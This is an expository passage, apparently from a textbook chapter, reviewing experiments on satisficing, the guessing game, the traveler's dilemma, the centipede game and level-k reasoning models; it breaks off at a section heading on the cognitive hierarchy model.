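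New York University students chose from lists of dollar amounts, each written out in words as a sum, such as "four plus eight minus five plus two". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved either three or seven additions and subtractions. The students knew the distribution of values, which averaged about $4 and could go up to $35. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and missed the best option 38 per cent of the time. These misses cost them an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of the best available amount.

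In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment and counted only the selection at that moment, so the students had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected. Caplin and colleagues used the points at which students stopped or went on to estimate the dollar value at which a typical student would stop. The table gives the failure rates from the first experiment and these stopping levels from the second.

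| Options | Operations in each | Missed the best option | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.84 |

Two results support satisficing. If people examine options one by one and understand each before moving on, they should switch only to higher amounts. For almost 70 per cent of the students, more than nine in ten switches were to a higher amount. The estimated stopping levels also correctly classified about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue with the simple sums and 78 per cent with the complicated ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The fit was far from perfect, and a few students clearly followed some other rule.

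Caplin and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. The first was that students searched for a fixed time. However, those who found a high value at once stopped early, while those who made the most changes took much longer. The second was that students looked at every option but made arithmetic errors. When fitted to the data, a model based on this explanation predicted that students would miss the best option 44 per cent of the time in the hardest lists of the second experiment, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time. Errors that large would also have led them to switch to worse options more often than they did.

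People who stop at a fixed level may still be optimising. In the house sale, the optimal level falls as the deadline approaches because refused offers disappear. In the first experiment, however, the options stayed on the screen, so if each one takes the same effort to check, the optimal rule is to stop at a fixed level. That level should be lower for harder sums, and participants did stop at lower levels when the sums were harder. But it should not depend on the length of the list, since the benefit of checking one more option depends only on the best amount found so far and the distribution of values.

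The students' levels nevertheless rose with the length of the list. For simple sums in the first experiment, the levels were about $10 with 10 options and $16 with 40. For someone who cares only about expected winnings, both levels are optimal only if the effort of checking a sum is equivalent to losing about 32 cents in the short list and 6 cents in the long one, although the sums were equally hard. In the second experiment, the optimal level falls during the round because later selections are less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students lowered theirs. They suggest that people use a rule of thumb from everyday life, where searching a larger set may help them learn what is available.

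The order of search mattered too. About half the students in the second experiment tended to work down the screen, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In another experiment with sums of mixed difficulty, students also tended to start with the easy ones. Knowing these habits helps predict which satisfactory option a person will reach first, which Simon had no way to do.

Researchers can also record what people look at. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) points out that a satisficer who stops before seeing everything should choose the last item she looked at. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and how they stopped searching had features of both satisficing and optimal search.

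### When satisficers play each other

In a game, whether an action is satisfactory depends on what the other players do. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) allows for this by keeping equilibrium but relaxing the requirement of a best response. Each player may use any of her k best actions against what the other players do. With k = 1 this is a Nash equilibrium without mixing, and larger values of k allow more outcomes. In some games the concept excludes very little, and if each player has only two actions and k = 2, it excludes nothing. But the share of such games shrinks toward zero as games get larger.

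Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) modelled two players who play the same game repeatedly without forming beliefs about each other. Each player repeats her last action if its payoff was at least her aspiration level. If the payoff was lower, she may switch, and a bigger shortfall makes switching more likely. Her aspiration level moves slowly towards the payoffs she has been getting, with an occasional random disturbance. Karandikar and colleagues proved that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both players end up cooperating most of the time if aspirations adjust slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough.

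Two satisficing players can settle on mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma, even though informing always pays more than staying quiet in a single round. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both stay quiet and 1 if both inform, while a player who informs alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both have aspiration levels between 1 and 3, only mutual silence satisfies them both. Both are disappointed if both inform, and the quiet player is disappointed if only one informs. The players therefore keep switching until they happen to stay quiet in the same round, and then they stop. Aspirations that adjust slowly will still be between 1 and 3 when that happens.

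*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) explains why a player doesn't learn to exploit the other's silence. Suppose both players have aspirations near 3 and one of them tries informing. She gets 4 and is inclined to inform again, but the other player gets 0 and becomes inclined to inform as well. Soon both are informing and getting 1, which disappoints them and starts them back towards silence. The pattern looks like deliberate punishment, although neither player plans it or even needs to know what the other did.

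The result depends on how aspirations form. If both players have come to expect only 1, mutual informing satisfies them, and nothing in the rule makes them try anything else. In Karandikar and colleagues' model, players eventually leave this outcome because random disturbances occasionally raise someone's aspirations. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), both mutual silence and mutual informing can be stable, depending on the players' initial aspirations. Slow adjustment can also help one player at the other's expense. Napel (2002) simulated satisficers who repeatedly bargain over a sum of money, and found that those who were slow to lower their aspirations tended to get better deals.

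Bendor and colleagues argued in 1994 that cooperation would not survive if players drew new partners at random from a large population, because a player who informed would move on before her victim could respond. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied such a population under different assumptions. Their players shared a single aspiration level based on how the whole population was doing, and cooperation partially survived.

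## Experiments in which players choose at the same time

Satisficers who play each other repeatedly can adjust to results without predicting them. Someone playing a game for the first time has no results to adjust to, so she has to work out from the rules and payoffs what the others are likely to do. Experiments on this initial play are the most direct test of whether such reasoning leads to equilibrium. Three of the best known use games that take only a minute to explain.

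### The guessing game

In one game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100. Whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and people who tie share it. Economists often call this the beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will like best.

The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than 66.7, and a rational player has no reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, the target can't be more than 44.4. If everyone also expects the others to see it, the limit falls to 29.6, and it keeps falling towards 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Each step assumes one more layer of belief in other people's rationality, as with the deletion of dominated strategies earlier, but here the argument needs infinitely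 many steps.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with ten groups of 15 to 18 people, for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. In some groups the target was half the average or four-thirds of it. With four-thirds, everyone guessing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone guessing 100. Each group played four rounds, but only the first shows initial play.

| Target | Players | Equilibrium guess | Average first guess | Target, given all the guesses |
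|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ of the average | 48 | 0 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| ⅔ of the average | 67 | 0 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| 4/3 of the average | 51 | 0 or 100 | 60.1 | 80.2 |

Nobody guessed 0 in the seven groups where it was the only equilibrium, and only 6 per cent guessed below 10.

The guesses were not random either, since they rose with the target fraction and fell into clusters. Nagel started from 50, the average guess of people who pick numbers blindly, and multiplied it repeatedly by the target fraction. With two-thirds, this gives 33.3 after one step, 22.2 after two and 14.8 after three. Almost half of the guesses in the two-thirds groups were in the ranges 30 to 37 and 20 to 25, which Nagel counted as close to 33.3 and 22.2. These ranges contain only 14 of the 101 whole numbers available. Results with a target of one-half were similar, and in all the groups only 6 to 10 per cent of people went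 three or more steps.

Later research supports a starting point in the middle of the range. Øvlisen's *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2009) describes an internet version of the game that raised the upper limit from 100 to 180 for some people who had already played once. The equilibrium stayed at 0, but guesses rose roughly in proportion to the limit.

We would expect a player who thinks the others will guess about 33 to guess 22, but that guess doesn't show how many steps of reasoning she can manage. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) point out in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* that a person who can manage only three steps makes the same guess as a fully rational person who believes that everyone else stops after two.

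### Why the equilibrium guess loses

Anyone who had guessed 0 in Nagel's two-thirds groups would have lost. The target was about 24.5, and any number between 0 and 49 is closer to that than 0 is. The averages differed little from group to group, so a guess of 24 would have been within 3 of the target in all four.

Playing the equilibrium strategy is the same as playing well only if the other players play their equilibrium strategies too. Someone who guesses 0 because she expects everyone else to do the same has chosen rationally, but her belief is false. Someone who expects an average of 36 and guesses 24 has also chosen rationally, and her belief is nearly right, although 24 is not an equilibrium guess.

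*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results of three newspaper contests from 1997, which had many players of both kinds. The target was always two-thirds of the average, and readers had at least a week to think.

| Publication | Entries | Prize | Average guess | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (UK) | 1,476 | Two return air tickets to New York or Chicago | 18.9 | 13 |
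| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | About $800 | 25.5 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | About $600 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The most popular guesses were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium, which was 1 in the Spanish contest because guesses had to be at least 1. About 13 per cent of readers chose the equilibrium, and all of them lost.

Many readers also explained how they had chosen. Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 *Spektrum* readers whose comments showed that they had found the equilibrium. Of these, 21 guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 guessed higher, 19 of them below 10. These readers knew that 0 was the theoretical answer and expected some people to miss it, but they underestimated how many would.

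Twenty-one readers who said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes did much better as a group. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, a range that includes the winning number in all three contests, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. They may have been unusually keen players, but they also had information about how other people guess, which no one can get by reasoning about the rules.

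The best guess therefore depends on who is playing. When Nagel and colleagues studied groups made up mainly of game theorists and students of game theory, between 20 and 40 per cent of people guessed 0, so low guesses make more sense in such groups. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov and colleagues (2012) changed how sophisticated students believed their opponents were, and found that the number of steps of reasoning implied by the students' guesses depended heavily on those beliefs. So at least some people choose their guesses to suit the opponents they expect.

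### The traveler's dilemma

Only one guess wins the prize in the guessing game, so a player who is slightly off loses as much as one who is far off. In the traveler's dilemma, experimenters can change how much a player loses by choosing wrongly without changing the equilibrium. In this game, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner, separately, to claim compensation. It pays both owners the lower claim, then takes a penalty from the one who claimed more and gives it to the one who claimed less. If the claims are equal, both owners get what they claimed.

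Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published the best-known one-shot version in 2001, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. Fifty people made claims between 180 and 300 cents, with a penalty of either 5 or 180 cents. If the penalty is 5 and both players intend to claim 300, either could get 304 by claiming 299 instead. The other would then do better by claiming 298, and so on down to the minimum of 180. Undercutting by one cent is profitable whenever the penalty is more than one cent, so the equilibrium is 180 with both penalties.

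With the penalty of 180, the average claim was 201 and nearly 80 per cent of people claimed 180. With the penalty of 5, the average was 280 and about the same share claimed the maximum of 300.

The payoffs explain why so many people changed their claims. If the other player claims 180, a player who claims 300 gets nothing under the high penalty but 175 under the low penalty, only 5 cents less than if she had also claimed 180. Under the low penalty, a player who claims 180 also gives up a lot of money when the other player claims more, because she gets only 185. Suppose that four out of five opponents claim 300 and the fifth claims 200, which gives the observed average of 280. A claim of 300 then earns 279 on average, 94 cents more than the equilibrium claim of 180.

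However, a claim of 299 is slightly better than 300. It earns 4 cents more if the other player claims 300, 5 cents more if the other claims 299, and the same amount otherwise. A player who cares only about her own payoff should therefore never claim 300, whatever she expects the other to do. Most people claimed 300 anyway. If this was a mistake, it cost them only about 3 cents on average in the example, even though their claims were as far from equilibrium as the rules allowed.

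Generosity alone can't explain the high claims. Under both penalties, a pair earns the most money when both players claim 300, but most people claimed 180 when the penalty for being undercut was large.

### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

Goeree and Holt also used the matching pennies game from the discussion of mixed strategies. Row gets 80 cents and Column 40 at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), while Row gets 40 and Column 80 at the other two outcomes. In two other versions, they changed only Row's payoff at (Top, Left), raising it to 320 in one and lowering it to 44 in the other. Each version had 25 people in each role, who played it once.

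| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top, equilibrium | Top, actual | Left, equilibrium | Left, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |

Column's payoffs never changed, so in equilibrium only Column should have adjusted. When the payoff was 320, the people playing Column came fairly close to the equilibrium figure, but 24 of the 25 people playing Row chose Top.

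Those 24 people nevertheless chose well. Since 16 per cent of the column players chose Left, Top earned an average of 0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 40, or about 85 cents, while Bottom earned about 74. Most column players also did well, because Right earned them about 78 cents against these row players and Left only 42. The result is still not an equilibrium, because the four column players who chose Left would have earned more from Right. If they had switched, Bottom would have earned the row players 80 cents and Top only 40.

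The row players were also lucky. Top pays more than Bottom only if more than one column player in eight chooses Left, so Bottom would have been slightly better if three people had chosen Left instead of four. It is much easier to believe that the prospect of 320 cents attracted 24 people than that they all estimated this so precisely.

The size of the effect varies between experiments, and the near-unanimous choice of Top in the one-shot game is an extreme case. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reports that in studies with many rounds, people typically chose the action with the highest possible payoff about 59 to 64 per cent of the time when equilibrium predicted 50. In Leng and colleagues' own experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing, row players showed some preference for that action in the first round, but with the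 payoff of 320 their choices over 50 rounds were within about three percentage points of an even split. Leng and colleagues suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's point of view. Unlike the players in Goeree and Holt's experiment, those in Beijing also knew they would play many times, although Americans in other repeated experiments still favoured the high payoff.

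Theorists also disagree about what causes Goeree and Holt's results. According to Leng and colleagues, Mathias Erlei attributes most of the results to people's concern for each other's payoffs, while Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey attribute them to a dislike of unknown odds. Others explain them by allowing for mistakes, an approach covered in a later section.

### Did people understand the games?

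A player who doubts other people's rationality has a good reason to guess above 0 in a large group, but not when there are only two players. With two players, the target is two-thirds of the average of the two guesses, so it is always closer to the lower one. The lower guess therefore wins, and a guess of 0 can never lose.

Grosskopf and Nagel gave this two-person game to 132 first-year students in Barcelona who had no training in game theory. Only 13 guessed 0 in the first round, and 28 guessed more than 50. Their guesses did not differ significantly from the first guesses of other students in groups of 18. If people guessed high in large groups only because they doubted the others' rationality, they should have guessed 0 in pairs. Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that most players are boundedly rational themselves, rather than rational players allowing for the limits of others.

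Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2009), in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, offer a more radical explanation, that many people don't understand how choices lead to payoffs in the two-person game. When the researchers presented an equivalent game in a familiar setting, people did choose the action that can't lose. On this view, an experiment with the abstract version can't test game theory, because the participants aren't playing the game the experimenter has in mind.

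Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020), in *The one player guessing game*, measured this kind of confusion by asking 80 people in Berlin, mostly students, to play against themselves. Each person picked two numbers and earned more the closer each number was to two-thirds of the average of the two. Players had no opponent to predict, and the best answer was to pick 0 twice, but only 25 of them did so.

The same people then played against each other, again with payments that depended on distance from the target. Here 0 is no longer always the best choice, because a player should guess half of what she expects the other to guess. Of the 25 people who had solved the one-player game, 24 chose 0. They would have earned the most by guessing about 9, and they did not earn significantly more than the people who had failed to solve the one-player game. Having just found that 0 solved a similar puzzle may have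 encouraged them to choose it again, but they also understood the rules best, and that understanding led them to the equilibrium.

The largest study of confusion came from Denmark, where 19,196 people played Øvlisen's internet game for a prize of 5,000 kroner. About 2 per cent guessed 0. Øvlisen and Jean-Robert Tyran later invited people back and gave some of them a version with no uncertainty about what others would do, in which 0 was always the best guess. They concluded that individual errors could account for the usual pattern of guesses, including the peaks, and that only about a tenth of players were thinking strategically. More educated people were more likely to solve the second version, and their guesses in the original game were closer to the target.

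These results count against reading every guess of 33 or 22 as a considered reply to other people's limitations. They do not make equilibrium a better prediction of initial play, though, since people may also misunderstand new situations outside the laboratory. Confusion is also a poor explanation for the results of the traveler's dilemma, because people who had not understood the rules would have had little reason to lower their claims by an average of 79 cents when the penalty rose.

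### Stakes and the choice of games

Another objection is that people don't think hard when so little money is at stake. The newspaper contests show that the pattern also appears outside the classroom, but they are weak evidence about what people would do if a great deal depended on their guess. They offered prizes worth hundreds of dollars, and guesses still peaked at 33 and 22, but thousands of people entered. The Spanish and German prizes were worth about 22 cents per entrant, compared with about 80 cents per player in Nagel's laboratory experiment. Readers also had more time than the students and came from different backgrounds, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their guesses was due to the money.

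The traveler's dilemma is more informative about incentives. People moved to the equilibrium when departing from it became expensive, as the objection predicts. But under the low penalty, high claims earned more, so thinking harder about the money would not have led a player to claim 180. If all the payoffs were multiplied by a hundred, a player would lose a hundred times as much by claiming 180 against the same opponents.

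Goeree and Holt chose their games to make a point. They presented ten games, each in one version where behaviour fits the equilibrium and another where, after a change in the payoffs, it does not. The collection therefore doesn't measure how often equilibrium fails in games generally. It does show that a good fit can have causes other than equilibrium reasoning. In the symmetric version of matching pennies, people who choose without thinking will also split about evenly between Top and Bottom. In the traveler's dilemma with the high penalty, 180 is the only claim that guarantees a player 180 cents, while any higher claim could leave her with nothing. A cautious person could choose 180 by Simon's max-min rule without predicting anything about the other player.

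## Experiments in which players move in turn

When players move in turn, each can see what has happened so far, and backward induction often gives a single answer. The centipede game is the best-known test of whether people follow this reasoning. Each step is easy, but most people find the conclusion absurd.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal devised the centipede game in 1981, and Ken Binmore later named it after a version with 100 moves. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns with two pots of money. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot for the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots.

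In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey ran versions with four and six moves. The table gives the payoffs in the six-move game and the results when 29 pairs played it for the first time, as reported in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023).

| Move | Who decides | Ann gets if the game ends here | Bob gets | Games that ended here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | $0.40 | $0.10 | 0 |
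| 2 | Bob | $0.20 | $0.80 | 3 |
| 3 | Ann | $1.60 | $0.40 | 3 |
| 4 | Bob | $0.80 | $3.20 | 9 |
| 5 | Ann | $6.40 | $1.60 | 10 |
| 6 | Bob | $3.20 | $12.80 | 3 |
| Nobody takes | | $25.60 | $6.40 | 1 |

At move 6, Bob gets $12.80 by taking and $6.40 by passing, so he takes. At move 5, Ann can take $6.40 or pass and get $3.20 when Bob takes, so she takes. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, because a player who passes gets half as much if the other takes next. Ann should therefore take 40 cents at move 1, leaving Bob with 10 cents, even though both would get more if the game ended at move 3 or later.

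Few people play this way. McKelvey and Palfrey's 138 students played 662 games, some for higher stakes. Only 37 games ended at the first move, and in 23 nobody took. According to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), only one student took at every opportunity, while nine never took. One player went home with $75, whereas taking 40 cents in each of ten games would have earned $7, including the $3 fee for turning up.

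### What a pass can mean

Someone who passes may have failed to reason backwards, may doubt that the other player will do so, or may care how much the other player gets.

A small chance that the other player will pass is enough to justify passing. Suppose Ann passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3. She gets $0.20 if Bob takes at move 2 and $1.60 if he passes. If p is the probability that he passes, her expected payoff is 0.20(1 − p) + 1.60p, which is more than the $0.40 she would get by taking at move 1 if p is above 1/7. The payoffs keep the same proportions throughout, so this threshold applies at every move except the last.

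At each move in the 29 games in the table, more than one in seven players passed, although only four games reached move 6. Against those opponents, Ann would have earned about $1.46 on average by planning to take at move 3, and about $3.79 by waiting until move 5. As in the guessing game, the equilibrium strategy did badly because other people weren't following it, so passing early doesn't show that a player can't do the reasoning.

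At the last move, Bob no longer has to predict what Ann will do. Passing loses him $6.40 and gains Ann $22.40, so it is worthwhile if he values an extra dollar for Ann at more than about 29 cents of his own money. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that about one player in 20 is an altruist who always passes, and that the other players know this type exists. Altruists alone are too rare to make passing worthwhile for selfish players. But if Ann passes, Bob can't tell whether she is an altruist or a selfish player imitating one, so he may pass too, hoping to take a bigger pot later. Such imitation can raise the chance of a pass above one in seven. With a small allowance for random errors, this model fitted the results well.

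### Games in which passing creates no extra money

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, tested the altruism explanation by keeping the total in the two pots fixed. The pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. If each pot starts at $1.60, Ann can end the game at once with an equal split. If she passes, Bob can take $2.00 and leave her $1.20. If he passes too, she can take $2.30 and leave him $0.90.

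Passing creates no extra money in this game, so a player who wants to maximise the total has no reason to pass. A player who wants equal shares should take at once, and so should a selfish player who reasons backwards. Yet Engineering & Science reported that over half the games went past the first move, so altruism can't fully explain passing. The games still ended early, which fits the weaker incentive to pass. For passing to be worthwhile, Ann must now think Bob is more than 36 per cent likely to pass, compared with 14 per cent in the original game.

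Altruism might still matter when the pots grow. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) tests this with 151 people in Bilbao, who played 16 different six-move games and saw no results until the end. The total payoff grew in some games and stayed constant, shrank or went up and down in others. Someone who only wants the largest total should always pass when it grows and take at once when it shrinks.

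Iriberri and colleagues found that concern for others explained a negligible part of the departures from equilibrium. Most departures were consistent with limited steps of reasoning or with mistakes. However, the experiment was much better at detecting strong altruism than weak altruism, because in 26 of the 32 decisions the mildly altruistic type in their estimates would have made the same choice as a selfish equilibrium player. In 2017 Paul Healy did find evidence of social preferences by asking people about their beliefs and how they valued the outcomes, but he used only games in which the total payoff grows.

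### Chess players who stopped at once

Chess players are practised at thinking ahead, so they are less likely than most people to pass because they can't follow the reasoning. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play a six-move game for ten times McKelvey and Palfrey's original payoffs. The first player could stop at once for $4, and would get $256 if nobody ever stopped.

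In this experiment, 69 per cent of the first movers stopped at once. causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) breaks down the data from 211 games by chess title. All 26 grandmasters stopped at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next rank down, and 11 of the 15 Federation Masters. Among students who played each other, 7.5 per cent of first movers stopped at once.

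In a separate laboratory experiment, students came close to equilibrium when they played against chess players. Facing a chess player doesn't improve a student's own reasoning, so the students probably played differently because they expected different moves from their opponents. The chess players were also less likely to stop immediately when they faced students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and her assessment of her opponent's, rather than on altruism.

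Stopping at once is the best choice only if the other player is at least six times as likely to stop as to pass. Even in this group, opponents may have been less likely to stop than that. Eleven International and Federation Masters passed at the first move. Eight of their opponents then stopped, leaving the masters with $2 each, but three passed, and the masters they faced went on to collect $16 each. The eleven earned $5.82 on average, compared with $4 for stopping at once. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a group can be close to equilibrium without everyone in it choosing the most profitable action.

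### Chess players who passed

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the tournament experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments, and got almost the opposite result.

| Move | Players who reached it | Share who stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 4% |
| 2 | 98 | 10% |
| 3 | 88 | 19% |
| 4 | 71 | 35% |
| 5 | 46 | 59% |
| 6 | 19 | 63% |

None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first ended the game on the first move. First movers who passed also did well, earning an average of $44.85.

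The same players also played Race to 100, in which social preferences and beliefs about the opponent hardly matter. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10, and the other gets nothing. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because whatever number the opponent adds, she can then add the number that makes 100. By the same argument, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on back to 10. The second mover can always bring the total to 10 and can therefore always win.

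In a second version, players could add any number from 1 to 10. The key totals are then 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, and the first mover wins by starting with 1.

In the 1-to-9 version, a player reached the key total of 10 and made no mistakes afterwards in 57 per cent of games. In the 1-to-10 version, only 13 per cent of first movers started with 1 and made no mistakes afterwards. Levitt and colleagues think multiples of ten are easier to notice, so some of the success in the 1-to-9 version may have come from spotting a pattern rather than reasoning backwards. The race is also easier than backward induction in general, because a player only needs to work back through her own moves and never has to figure out what is best for her opponent.

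Still, 15 players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped on the first move. Two others in this group reached the last move and passed, which cost them $64 each. Seeing that passing loses money at that point takes no backward reasoning, so they more likely passed out of concern for the other player. Another 87 players failed to solve either race before the last key total, and they passed in the centipede game about as often as the 15 perfect players did. An inability to reason backwards therefore can't be the main reason these chess players passed.

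### Why the two chess studies disagree

The payoffs can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both studies. Skill can't explain it either, because all 26 grandmasters in one study stopped immediately and none of the 16 in the other did.

Unlike the players in the earlier study, the American players kept the same partner for the centipede game and both races. However, they didn't know in advance how many games they would play, and those who played the centipede game first stopped at once even less often, in about 2 per cent of cases. Players in the earlier study also knew that they were facing another chess player, whereas Levitt and colleagues told each player only that someone in another room was receiving the same instructions. At a chess tournament, though, most people probably guessed that their opponent was a chess player.

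Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, because they sometimes agree on draws in advance or arrange to share prize money. One grandmaster who reached the end of the game explained his decision to continue by saying of his opponent, "this man is my friend". This may well be why many of the Americans passed, but the evidence is anecdotal and doesn't explain why players in the earlier study cooperated so much less.

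Expectations could turn a modest difference between the groups into a very large one. A selfish player should stop at the first opportunity if nearly everyone else does, but she should pass if more than one opponent in seven is likely to pass. Two groups with equal skill and similar preferences could therefore behave very differently if they started with different beliefs about each other. This account fits both results but doesn't explain where the different beliefs came from.

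### Experience, stakes and the way people choose

Players move towards equilibrium with practice, but slowly. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed McKelvey and Palfrey's 281 four-move games, in which each student played nine or ten times against different opponents. With each additional game, play ended about 0.07 of a move earlier on average, which adds up to less than one move over ten games.

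Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the original design over ten rounds and found a somewhat faster move towards equilibrium. They then changed the game so that a player got nothing if the other player took. Games ended earlier, as we would expect, because Ann now needs at least a one in four chance that the other player will pass, up from one in seven, to make passing worthwhile.

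Higher stakes also made games end earlier. This is harder to explain by expected payoffs alone, because multiplying every payoff by the same amount doesn't change the one-in-seven threshold. Players may think more carefully when more money is involved, expect their opponents to do so, or be less willing to risk larger sums.

How experimenters collect the choices has a smaller effect. If Ann takes at move 1, the experimenter never learns what Bob would have done, so some studies ask both players for a plan in advance. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, compared three ways of doing this with 192 people at two Californian universities. Each person played six games, some with growing totals and some with a constant total, under each of these methods:

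- **Move by move:** players decided only when the game reached them.
- **Full plan:** players chose in advance whether to stop at each of their three possible moves.
- **Short plan:** players chose in advance to stop at their first, second or third move, or never.

Games ended at move 3.86 on average under both of the first two methods and at move 4.00 with the short plan, counting a game in which nobody stopped as 7. The difference is small but statistically significant. Equilibrium theory can't explain it, because it predicts that every game will end at move 1 under all three methods. Hu and colleagues attribute it partly to players' beliefs about opponents who choose at random. An opponent who picks at random from the short list stops at her first move a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for one who decides at random at each move. The result suggests that studies using short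 plans, such as the one in Bilbao, are slightly biased towards later stopping, but far too little to account for the gap between behaviour and equilibrium.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about his own money accepts any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer should offer as little as possible. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment in 1982. In the many experiments since, proposers have typically offered 40 or 50 per cent of the sum, and responders have often rejected offers below 20 per cent.

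These results also depart from the standard prediction, but they are weak evidence of limited reasoning. A responder who turns down $2 only has to compare $2 with nothing, without predicting anyone else's behaviour. He can understand the game perfectly and still prefer to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair split. In that case the prediction fails because it wrongly assumes that he cares only about money.

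A generous offer is also hard to interpret. A proposer who offers $4 because she expects responders to reject anything less is using backward induction correctly, with a realistic view of what responders want. But she may also offer $4 because she thinks a fair split is right. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, people give less but many still give something, which suggests that both motives are at work.

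Bargaining over several rounds requires more reasoning. Suppose two people have $5 to divide in at most three rounds, and after each rejection the sum halves and the other person makes the next offer. If the first two offers fail, the first player proposes again and can keep nearly all of the remaining $1.25. In the second round, the second player must therefore offer the first about $1.25 of the $2.50, which leaves about $1.25 for herself. So in the first round, an offer of about $1.25 out of $5 should be enough.

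Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues studied a three-round game of this kind in 2002. They hid the amounts for each round behind boxes on a computer screen and recorded which boxes people opened. Some people didn't look at the later amounts before making their first offer, so they could not have been using backward induction. The researchers also had people play against a computer programmed to maximise its own earnings, which removed any reason to be fair or to fear an angry rejection. Offers fell, but stayed above the equilibrium level until the players had a short lesson in backward induction.

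## Models of limited steps of reasoning

Those bargainers could follow the reasoning, but they stopped short of it. In the mid-1990s Nagel, and separately Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, proposed models in which people reason about each other for a few steps and then stop.

### The level-k model

The level-k model begins with a level-0 player, who doesn't think strategically and is usually assumed to choose each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is level 1, and so on.

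In the two-thirds guessing game, the levels match the steps Nagel counted from 50, so level 1 guesses 33.3 and level 2 guesses 22.2. If the target is a fraction p of the average, level k guesses 50pᵏ.

Players at level 1 and above may have wrong beliefs about others, but they make the best choice given those beliefs, so they never choose a strictly dominated action. Crawford and colleagues point out that level 0 need not describe any real player. It is a level-1 player's idea of other people, and estimates that properly allow for errors usually show few or no level-0 players.

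Low-level players sometimes reach the equilibrium without equilibrium reasoning. In Crawford's three-by-three table, where beliefs could cycle, a level-1 Row player expects Column to choose each action a third of the time. Middle is then worth 4 on average and each of her other actions is worth 2.33, so she picks Middle. A level-1 Column player picks Centre by the same arithmetic, and (Middle, Centre) is the equilibrium.

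In the traveler's dilemma, a level-1 player assumes that her opponent is level-0 and equally likely to make any claim from 180 to 300 cents. Her best claim is about 290 when the penalty is 5 cents and 180 when it is 180 cents. The average claims in the experiment were 280 and 201. The model doesn't explain why most people claimed exactly 300 under the low penalty, but against a level-0 opponent, claiming 300 instead of the best claim lowers expected earnings by less than half a cent.

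### The cognitive hierarchy model

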